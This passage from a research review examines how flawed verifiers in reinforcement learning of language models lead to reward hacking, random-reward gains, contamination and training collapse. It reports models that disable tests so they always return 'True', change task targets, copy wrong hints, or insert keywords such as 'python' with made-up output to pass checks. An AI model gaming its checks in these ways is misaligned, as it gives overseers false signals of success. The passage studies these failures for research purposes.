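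Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the extensional verifier and one with the stricter isomorphic verifier. In the extensional run, the scores from both verifiers rose together until about step 250. The extensional score then kept rising while the isomorphic score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the isomorphic run, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero throughout.

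Each verifier was used in only one run, so the timing could easily differ in another attempt. Still, the runs differed only in the verifier. In the first run, the model's ability to find real rules stopped improving but did not collapse, so a team waiting for true accuracy to fall would not have noticed a problem.

A program can contain the same kind of shortcut if it stores the expected output for every test. It passes those tests without computing anything but fails on new inputs, much as an answer that only lists trains fails when the trains are renamed.

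### Hacking or weak supervision?

The lists of trains are reward hacking by any ordinary standard. The task is to find a rule that captures the pattern, but the verifier accepts a list, which isn't such a rule.

It is less clear whether Miracle Steps count as reward hacking. Someone who wanted only the answer got the right one, and the reward never depended on rigour. A good student might make several of the other mistakes, such as forgetting to rule out x = 0. On this view, the supervision is merely weak. It rewards only part of what the designers wanted, like the owner who rewards the robot for two rooms and forgets the third.

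The opposing argument is that designers reward right answers because they want a model that can solve new problems. A right answer normally suggests that the model's method works, but not if the model remembered the answer or made errors that happened to cancel out. Those shortcuts will probably fail once the numbers change. Since they earn the same reward as a sound method, training can strengthen both.

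One test is whether training makes unsound solutions a larger share of the accepted ones. It did in the train puzzles, once the run was long enough. Whether it does for Miracle Steps is still unknown, because Mang and colleagues compared two kinds of reward rather than the same model before and after training. Their results show that rewarding only final answers is weak supervision, since it leaves many unsound solutions in place, but they don't show that training caused those solutions.

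### Gains from a coin toss

If a model has already seen the test problems, its score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a 50% chance of being rewarded, whether or not it was correct. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1.

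When the reward is random, this can't be reward hacking, because every response is equally likely to be rewarded. The result matters because researchers often treat a rising benchmark score as proof that the model is learning the right thing from the reward.

OLMo-2 and Llama models improved little with the random and wrong-label rewards, and some got worse. The Qwen model's gains were also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised its accuracy by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended, all the substitutes for correct rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

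Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 solutions contained Python, even though the model could not run it, and those solutions were right more often than the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share to 95.6%. Making every response begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same sentence cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

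They suggest that random rewards strengthen existing habits through clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each update can move the model. Once the probability of a word-piece has changed by about 20%, GRPO ignores further pushes in the same direction but still counts pushes back. In an example from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a word-piece with a probability of 50% can hit the limit on either side, at 40% or 60%, so the effects roughly cancel. One at 85% would hit the upper limit only at 102%, which is impossible. Clipping can therefore block downward pushes on that word-piece but never upward ones, so likely choices tend to become more likely.

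### Leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues accept this mechanism but think it mainly brings back memorized answers. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, without having seen the whole question. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released in 2025, the Qwen model completed none. The MATH-500 problems had almost certainly been in Qwen's training data, a flaw called contamination.

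The team then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each requiring five or ten calculations. Rewarding correct answers produced steady gains. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model. The test removes the leak, but long decimal arithmetic is not much like competition mathematics, and habits that help with one may not help with the other.

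Part of the original gain may also come from a low starting point. The chat template, the standard formatting around a question, badly hurt the untrained Qwen model's performance. According to Wu and colleagues, much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its level without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object similarly to several reports of gains from reinforcement learning. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt.

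Other experiments suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before the run became unstable. They argue that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it gives fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. However, they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1, so the result shows that the effect extends beyond Qwen but does not rule out contamination.

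They also dispute the role of clipping. In their runs with the Qwen model, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose with it switched off. When Shao and colleagues switched it off, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided leaked problems by using newly generated word problems. They tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training. Early versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but hardly at all with random ones. Versions from the final stage of training, which used more high-quality and task-focused text, sometimes improved a lot with random rewards too.

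Results with random rewards varied so much between runs that a single lucky run could be very misleading. One version from that final stage started at 13.5%, and the best of 16 random-reward runs raised it to 80.0%, but the average gain across those runs was only 4.5 points. With a different set of responses to learn from, the average gain was 13.7 points.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced every question with random word-pieces and kept only the instruction to solve a math problem. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no problems to remember and the reward contained no information, so training must have led the model to make better use of something it could already do.

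Gupta and Joshi regard the cause as an open question, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines contaminated Qwen models and identifies layers that appear to switch them from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model's answer goes from wrong to right during training, which assumes part of what needs explaining. Contamination probably accounts for much of the Qwen result on MATH-500, but the OLMo-2 experiments show that gains can occur without it, though they are smaller on average and only occasionally large.

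Whatever the cause, a random-reward run is a useful control, and Shao and colleagues recommend including one and testing several model families. In their own experiment, subtracting the random-reward gain from the 29.1-point gain with correct rewards leaves only 7.7 points as the extra benefit of rewarding correct answers. This estimate is rough because the two kinds of training changed the model differently. With correct rewards, the model used Python more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in words.

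## Why does training make an exploit more common?

When a verifier has a systematic flaw, training usually makes exploits of that flaw more common. These exploits may increase along with correct answers or replace them.

### Training as a filter

In the simplest case, training only filters out rejected responses. Suppose that it includes a KL penalty and continues until it reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty. The model's probabilities are then

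new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty and ∝ means "proportional to", because the probabilities still have to add up to 1. If an accepted response earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same number, exp(1/β), before this rescaling. Correct answers and hacks both count as accepted, so the ratio between them stays the same.

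Take a problem on which the model starts with 20% correct answers, 5% hacks and 75% rejected answers:

| | Correct | Hacks | Rejected | Hacked share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Optimum with β = 0.5 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 20% |
| Optimum as β approaches 0 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

Full filtering makes both hacks and correct answers four times as frequent. Hacks rise from one answer in twenty to one in five. If the verifier rejects no correct answers, filtering alone cannot lower true accuracy, so a fall in true accuracy means that training has done something other than filter.

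Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this known result as a baseline for their experiments. They point out that it holds for each problem separately but can fail for the average over a dataset. For example, suppose 80% of responses to an easy problem pass and a tenth of those are hacks, while 10% of responses to a hard problem pass and half of those are hacks. At the start, hacks make up 14% of all accepted answers. After full filtering, every response to both problems passes, so the two problems count equally and the overall hacked share rises to 30%, even though the share within each problem has not changed. A rising hacked share in a training log is therefore weak evidence that training favours hacks over correct answers.

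### Common answers gain faster

In practice, training updates the model in many small steps. When the model gives a rewarded answer more often, that answer appears in more of the sampled responses, so training raises its probability more times.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that each possible response has its own adjustable score, and that a higher score makes the response more probable. On average, a training step changes a score in proportion to

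probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

In the example above, the average reward is 0.25. If all the correct answers are one identical response, its score rises by 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15, while the hack's score rises by 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0375. A filter would have raised both by the same amount. Here the hacked share falls, but if the starting frequencies were swapped, it would rise. Li and colleagues call this rich-get-richer behaviour, as does the research group Geodesic in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post on how the starting model shapes what reinforcement learning produces.

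But correct solutions to a mathematics problem are rarely identical. If the 20% consists of twenty different solutions at 1% each, each solution's score rises by only 0.0075, a fifth of the hack's gain. The hack then becomes more common relative to each of them, although correct answers are four times as common in total. This may partly explain why a single bracket or a stock opening phrase can come to dominate a training run. In a real language model, though, the solutions share words and methods, so rewarding one also makes the others more likely.

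### When hacks outgrow correct answers

Moya and colleagues analyse the general case, in which changing the model's weights for one response affects the others. They write p for the share of responses that the verifier accepts, which is also the verifier reward, and q for the hacked share. They assume that the verifier rejects no correct answers and that training follows the exact average gradient in infinitely small steps. Under these assumptions p never falls. True accuracy is p × (1 − q), and it changes at the rate

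(1 − q) × (rate of change of p) − p × (rate of change of q)

The first product is the accuracy gained because more answers pass, and the second is the accuracy lost because a larger share of the passing answers are hacks. Verifier reward rises while true accuracy falls if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some point in the run.

Suppose that 60% of responses pass and 30% of those are hacks, so true accuracy is 42%. If the pass rate rises by one percentage point, accuracy gains about 0.7 points. If the share of passing responses that are hacks also rises by one point, accuracy loses about 0.6 points, so it still improves slightly. If that share rises by two points instead, the loss is about 1.2 points, and accuracy falls by about half a point overall even though the reward has gone up.

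To find out when the hacked share grows, Moya and colleagues compare three directions in which the weights could move. Call them s_G, s_H and s_N. Each is the direction that most quickly raises the (log) probability of one group of responses: correct answers for s_G, hacks for s_H and rejected answers for s_N. The hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q × ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. The double bars give the length of a direction, so the squared term can't be negative.

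Moya and colleagues call the part before the plus sign correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. For instance, if correct answers follow the requested format more often than rejected ones, and hacks always follow it, learning the format helps hacks most. If correct answers differ from rejected ones mainly in their careful calculation, which hacks lack, leakage is likely to be negative and to hold hacking back.

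The term after the plus sign is the hack bias. Hacks earn reward too, so they contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. As that share grows, hacks contribute more to each update, which can increase their share further. The condition applies to only one moment in training, because all three directions change as the model learns.

Moya and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation with eight problems. Each problem had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses, and the simulated model had just four adjustable weights. Two-thirds of its responses passed at the start. The researchers varied the hacked share and kept everything else the same:

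| Starting hacked share | Leakage at the start | Hack bias at the start | Sum | True accuracy as verifier reward rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose throughout the recorded run |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | +0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | +1.0 | Fell from the start |

The sum changes sign at a hacked share of 0.25. In the run that started at 0.3, the hacked share grew from the beginning, but acceptance initially rose fast enough to compensate. Replacing the four weights with a small neural network produced the same three outcomes.

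The value of 0.25 applies only to this simulation. Moya and colleagues kept the starting hacked share at 0.3 and changed only the rejected responses. True accuracy fell after a brief rise when leakage was +1, but rose throughout when it was −3. Two models with the same pass rate and share of hacks can therefore develop in opposite ways, depending on what their failed answers look like.

The team also trained a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which has 0.5 billion parameters. The task was to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table and write out the resulting 12 digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt also contained a hint whose last two digits were right but whose first ten contained at least one error, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the verifier with a wrong answer.

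The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds without a KL penalty, using 320 responses in all. On new prompts, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%, and the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8%. The results moved in the same directions in all five repetitions, and in five more that started from a different mixture.

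Filtering, by contrast, would have raised correctness to about 44%. However, the conditions strongly favoured hacking. Hacks already made up more than half of the accepted answers, the exploit appeared in every prompt, and copying is much easier than working out 12 digits. The experiment shows that GRPO can eliminate correct answers from a language model's output, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens with an exploit the model rarely uses.

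### Wrong answers that many problems accept

The same wrong answer can pass on one problem and fail on another. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on a failure on one problem can also make the wrong answer less likely where it would have passed. Li and colleagues studied this effect with 64 single-digit multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9.

Their model was a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, but with only about 100,000 parameters. Every answer was a two-digit string from 00 to 99, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of each of the 100 answers at every step instead of estimating it from samples.

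For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one chosen wrong string. The versions ranged from a different wrong string for each of the 64 problems to a single one shared by all of them. Every version accepted 64 wrong problem-and-answer pairs, so the verifier's nominal error rate stayed the same.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture that included a few of the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. After this training, the model had a true accuracy of 44.1% and a hacked share of 0.128. They then trained it with reinforcement learning for 400 steps in each condition and repeated every run ten times. For each condition and repetition, they reported the smallest learning rate, or size of update, that brought verifier reward within 0.001 of the best result.

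When each wrong string passed on only one problem, the average hacked share fell to 0.025 and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When the same wrong string passed on every problem, the hacked share ended at 0.160 and true accuracy at 84.0%. So training strongly suppressed the wrong strings that passed on only one problem, while the string that passed on every problem persisted.

The average of 0.160 is only weak evidence that the universal wrong answer became more common. Its standard error was 0.050, and one run that reached 0.56 raised it considerably. Five of the ten runs finished above the starting average and five below it.

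At larger learning rates the growth is unmistakable. The table shows how the average hacked share changed from its starting value with Adam, a standard method for updating a network's weights:

| Learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on one problem | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

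At every learning rate in the table, the hacked share ended higher when all the problems accepted the same wrong answer. Whether it rose or fell from its starting value depended on the learning rate. With GRPO and eight sampled answers per problem, a learning rate of 0.001 was enough to produce changes of −0.098 and +0.623. For the universal wrong answer, verifier reward rounded to 1.000 at the three largest rates, even though the change in hacked share ranged from +0.028 to +0.869.

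GRPO's advantages help to explain the pattern. Without division by the standard deviation, an accepted answer has an advantage of 1 minus the pass rate, and a rejected answer has an advantage of minus the pass rate. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 07 equally often on every problem, and 60% of the problems accept it. When half of all answers pass, the average push on 07 is

0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1

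When 90% of answers pass, it becomes

0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.3

When the pass rate is high, training reinforces a passing answer only slightly and penalizes a failing one heavily, so it starts to remove a wrong answer that it had been reinforcing. In this simplified case, training reinforces the wrong answer on average as long as the share of problems that accept it exceeds the pass rate. A wrong answer that passes on every problem is never penalized, but its share of accepted answers does not necessarily grow, because training also reinforces the correct answers.

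More generally, whether training makes a wrong answer more common depends on how much of the model's tendency to give it falls on problems that accept it. Li and colleagues confirmed this by starting every condition from the same model, which gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on all problems. Training eventually suppressed that answer unless every problem accepted it. Their formula describes only one of several ways that problems influence each other, and they found the others to be about as strong. The formula can suggest the direction of change but can't predict the final hacked share.

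To test whether the shared weights caused this pattern, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network and trained the copies separately. Each doubling of the number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer added about 0.021 to the change in hacked share with shared weights, but only 0.002 with separate copies, which was not distinguishable from zero. The separate copies also kept a true accuracy of 95.9% when every problem accepted the same wrong answer. This is strong evidence that sharing caused the pattern, because both setups used the same architecture and starting weights.

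A KL penalty moved the model back towards the filter result. This was harmful when training without the penalty would have suppressed the hacks. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 restored the original hacked share and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

In another experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong answers for every problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. The researchers repaired the verifier so that it rejected either the shared answer or all 64 specific ones. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but true accuracy after training was 98.7% when the verifier rejected the shared answer and 90.9% when it rejected the specific ones. At a learning rate of 0.003, the gap was 38 percentage points.

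The experiment's small scale makes these calculations exact but limits how far they apply to large models. The shared mistake here is the same two-digit string every time. In a language model, it is more likely to be a habit that takes different forms, such as overwriting whatever tests a task provides. Li and colleagues also planted the wrong answers in the model's earlier training, so the experiment can't show how a model discovers an exploit.

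### Inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's hacking comes from training. Some think a trained model mostly inherits its hacks from the starting model, much as the filter result predicts. Others think training amplifies a rare exploit until it dominates.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most careful evidence for inheritance. Zhang trained three coding models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task. Zhang then ran the accepted programs through about a hundred more tests per task to find incorrect programs that had passed the original ones.

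For the Qwen model, the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests averaged 14.5% in the first quarter of the 400 steps and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. The share was also flat for the Llama model and fell for the DeepSeek model. Only about half of the Qwen failures were real bugs. Most of the others came from unusual inputs, time limits or flaws in the additional tests. The share of programs with real bugs did not grow either.

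Training had many chances to reinforce wrong programs. In 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, so only wrong programs received positive advantage. But Zhang found that the untrained models already made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among accepted programs from the untrained models as among those from the trained models.

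Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. The evidence supports this for these models over 400 steps, but the conclusion may not hold for longer runs. Success on new MBPP tasks improved by less than 3 percentage points, so the models had changed little overall, and five runs per model could miss a slow increase.

Model-based verifiers can produce a similar plateau. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training on medical and science questions, with a language model checking each response against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger judges then reviewed the criteria that this verifier had newly marked as satisfied. With the better of two verifiers, the panel rejected 15% to 21% of these in medicine and 19% to 28% in science. The rejection rate, which indicates hacking, showed no upward trend during training.

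*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides strong evidence for amplification. In its number game, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test. It can edit both files, so it can pass by changing the target or by making the test always return "True".

The researchers fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only solutions that passed the test. Around 1.2% of them were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked, but many began to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked more than 96% of the time.

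Filtering can't account for all of this. It could make hacks dominate on problems that a model almost never solves, but it would not make the model worse at problems it can solve. Khalifa and colleagues found that some models abandoned correct solutions as hacking spread.

The starting model still mattered a great deal. Without the contaminated fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack, and Llama3.1-8B did not learn to even with it. Earlier training also influenced which exploit became most common. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B hacked almost entirely by disabling the test, a trick o4-mini had used. Qwen2.5-3B had no such fine-tuning, and in about 60% of its responses it changed the target to a number it could reach. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* similarly describes models that often learned to exploit loopholes built into four environments,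 without being told to look for them.

Li and colleagues suggest that the two sets of results differ because the exploits differ. Zhang's models passed by exploiting gaps in the tests for individual tasks, whereas disabling the test in the number game works on every problem, so training never penalises it. This explanation also fits the brackets and the lists of trains.

The explanation is plausible but untested in large models. Li and colleagues have not measured how widely the exploits worked in the studies by Zhang and by Khalifa and colleagues, and those studies also used different models, tasks and fine-tuning. Zhang's results fit the explanation only partly, because local errors stayed about as common as before, while training usually suppressed them in the multiplication experiment.

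If the explanation is right, more varied training could suppress narrow tricks and favour broader ones. An extreme case is reasoning about how to get the reward, a strategy that could work in any environment. The post *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model in which this reasoning can come to dominate from a very low starting probability if the training is diverse enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make such traits more common, which could be used to test these arguments in actual training runs.

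On present evidence, hacking originates in the starting model and training amplifies it. The starting model largely determines which exploits training can find, but a low starting rate offers little protection when an exploit works on almost every problem, as the rise from nearly zero to 96% shows. Errors that pass on a few problems and fail on the rest are the most likely to stay at their original rate or become rarer.

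## Which errors in the checker slow learning, and which ruin it?

A verifier that makes frequent random errors usually does less harm than one with a single consistent flaw. Random errors mostly slow training, because they give the model no pattern to learn. But if the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can stop improving, and if producing such answers interferes with the task, training can destroy abilities the model already had.

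### Random errors and Youden's index

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a randomly erring verifier with one number, Youden's index:

J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts. J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and a coin toss has a J of 0.

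Under GRPO, the average advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of the theory, with one correct and one wrong response, the share of wrong responses w changes at the rate

−learning rate × (J / standard deviation) × w² × (1 − w)²

Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. If J is above 0, wrong responses die out. If J is 0, the model drifts, and if J is below 0, wrong responses take over. Halving J from 1 to 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed but does not change the final result.

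Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for two epochs, or 1,410 steps, and flipping the verifier's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of new problems. The table shows averages over five runs:

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
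| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. But the noisy runs were still less accurate than the clean one when training ended, so the experiment doesn't show that they would reach the same accuracy. The two runs with a J of 0.3 also suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, although the difference is small.

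With a KL penalty, the theory predicts a worse final model. Noise weakens the reward but not the pull towards the starting model, so the two balance at a lower accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with a KL penalty and a fixed number of epochs in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. In another study they cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is still 0.4, so a positive J does not guarantee that training will work.

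### How much noise is too much?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In a randomly chosen fraction of the groups of 16 responses, they swapped passes and failures on every test.

At noise rates up to 20%, the average score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached without noise. At 30% noise, it was 2 points lower. The best score in each run fell by 8 points at 40% noise and by 30 points at 50%. These figures come from a few runs per setting and only 90 test problems, and a loss of nearly 3 points at 20% noise is within the margin of uncertainty.

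Training tolerates this kind of noise because inverting a whole group's results simply reverses its advantages. If that happens with probability r, the average advantage is

(1 − 2r) × the correct advantage

At 20% noise, 60% of the training signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. Errors in scoring individual responses do more harm than inverting whole groups, because they change which responses in a group look best. At a rate of 10%, individual errors lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, while inverting whole groups lowered it only to 89.1%.

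The researchers also drew new noise every time the model returned to a problem. The model went through the 374 tasks roughly 33 times over about 260 rounds of rollouts, so the errors on each task had many chances to cancel out, whereas a real test suite accepts the same wrong program every time.

Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that judged solutions by predicting the test results. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 87.1% and ended at 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% by step 39 and fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The researchers did one training run per judge and did not establish whether the model had learned a particular exploit.

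### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier to see how each affected training. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four responses to each.

They distinguish four outcomes. Training is ideal if the verifier makes essentially no errors. It is delayed if true accuracy lags behind the ideal run but eventually reaches a similar level. It plateaus if accuracy rises and then settles well below the ideal level, and it collapses if accuracy eventually falls. The table gives the accuracy of each trained model on 500 new problems:

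| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
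| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.4 points. Accepting only the wrong answers that contained "python" lowered it by 85 points, even though few wrong answers contained the word at first. The model also lost abilities it had before training. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 86% of problems at the start but only 4% after the collapse.

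"Delay" understates the harm in some of these runs. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind the ideal run when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. In general, though, a model can learn to avoid systematic false negatives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat certain English words, which got its answers past the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. A model has no such workaround if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of problems.

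With the near-miss error, the plateau began quickly. When the correct answer was 79.637, the verifier accepted anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. By about step 50, the false positive rate was close to 1 because nearly every wrong answer was near enough to pass. Almost all responses then received the same reward, so training had little to reinforce. The model had seen only 3,200 problems by then, each once. All the runs lasted a single epoch, so repetition did not contribute to the damage, and a one-epoch limit would not have cut any of them short.

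Making this verifier stricter, by accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer, left the models less accurate in the end, especially OLMo, even though the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the model to miss in one direction, whereas a two-sided tolerance rewards answers that are too high and too low alike.

The pattern held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. With one variant of GRPO, however, accuracy under the near-miss verifier plateaued only until about step 200, then began to fall slightly.

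### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

A model could exploit either keyword by adding it to an otherwise normal solution. With "Certainly", it did roughly that, opening with "Certainly!" and then usually working out the sum correctly. With "python", it wrote a short program that it could not run and made up the output, which was −33.0534 in one response to the sum above. Training had reinforced the whole style of answer that came with "python", and that style was bad for arithmetic.

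Egashira and colleagues measure this link with the conditional advantage of a phrase:

conditional advantage = average true advantage of the responses that contain the phrase

The true advantage is the advantage GRPO would calculate with a perfect verifier. Suppose two of four responses are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. If a phrase appears in both correct responses and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is the average over those three responses, (1 + 1 − 1) / 3, or about +0.33. A positive value means that responses with the phrase tend to be better than the others.

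To test the measure, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases and trained a separate OLMo model for each, with a verifier that accepted any response containing the phrase. These runs lasted up to 300 steps. Four of them illustrate the results:

| Phrase | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | Uses the phrase while adding correctly |
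| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | Uses the phrase while adding correctly |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | Repeats the instructions without answering |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | Answers correctly without the phrase |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to produce a plateau, even if they were fairly rare at first, because they spread along with correct answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause a collapse if they were common and to disappear if they were rare. All the phrases started in 5% to 15% of responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploits that a model almost never uses.

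The same flaw can therefore ruin one model and leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned as well as with a perfect verifier. The near-miss error hurt this model more than it hurt the others, causing its training to collapse at most tolerances, probably because it could already give nearly correct answers.

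How reliably an exploit works also matters. When "python" got answers accepted only 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten also helped, turning the plateaus into something close to a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

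### Errors confined to single problems

A wrong reference answer affects only one problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that used a model's own wrong answers as the entire answer key, which lowered the MATH-500 score by 9 points.

Gaps in programming tests can do even less harm. In the MBPP experiment described earlier, Zhang also trained matching models with rewards from the larger set of tests. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but on new tasks the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower than the matching models, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. In a follow-up that doubled the length of training, false positives did not increase.

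### Rewards for explaining a decision

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true quality of a response can be calculated exactly, whereas researchers can only estimate it in most experiments. Access rules allow or block a request from an AI agent based on ten features, such as the user's role and level of authentication, and a language model has to explain the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of features, so a program can check them all and find which features were enough to force each decision.

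The true score, which the researchers call faithfulness, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of cited features that really mattered, and recall is the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers. The formula is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three features forced a decision and the model cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, recall is 1, precision is 3/8, and the F1 score is about 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features are sufficient gives the same explanation full marks.

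The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps with the exact score and with seven kinds of degraded verifier. The model's true score before training was 0.731. Where a cell has two numbers, each comes from a separate run.

| Verifier | Selection error | Steps without a signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
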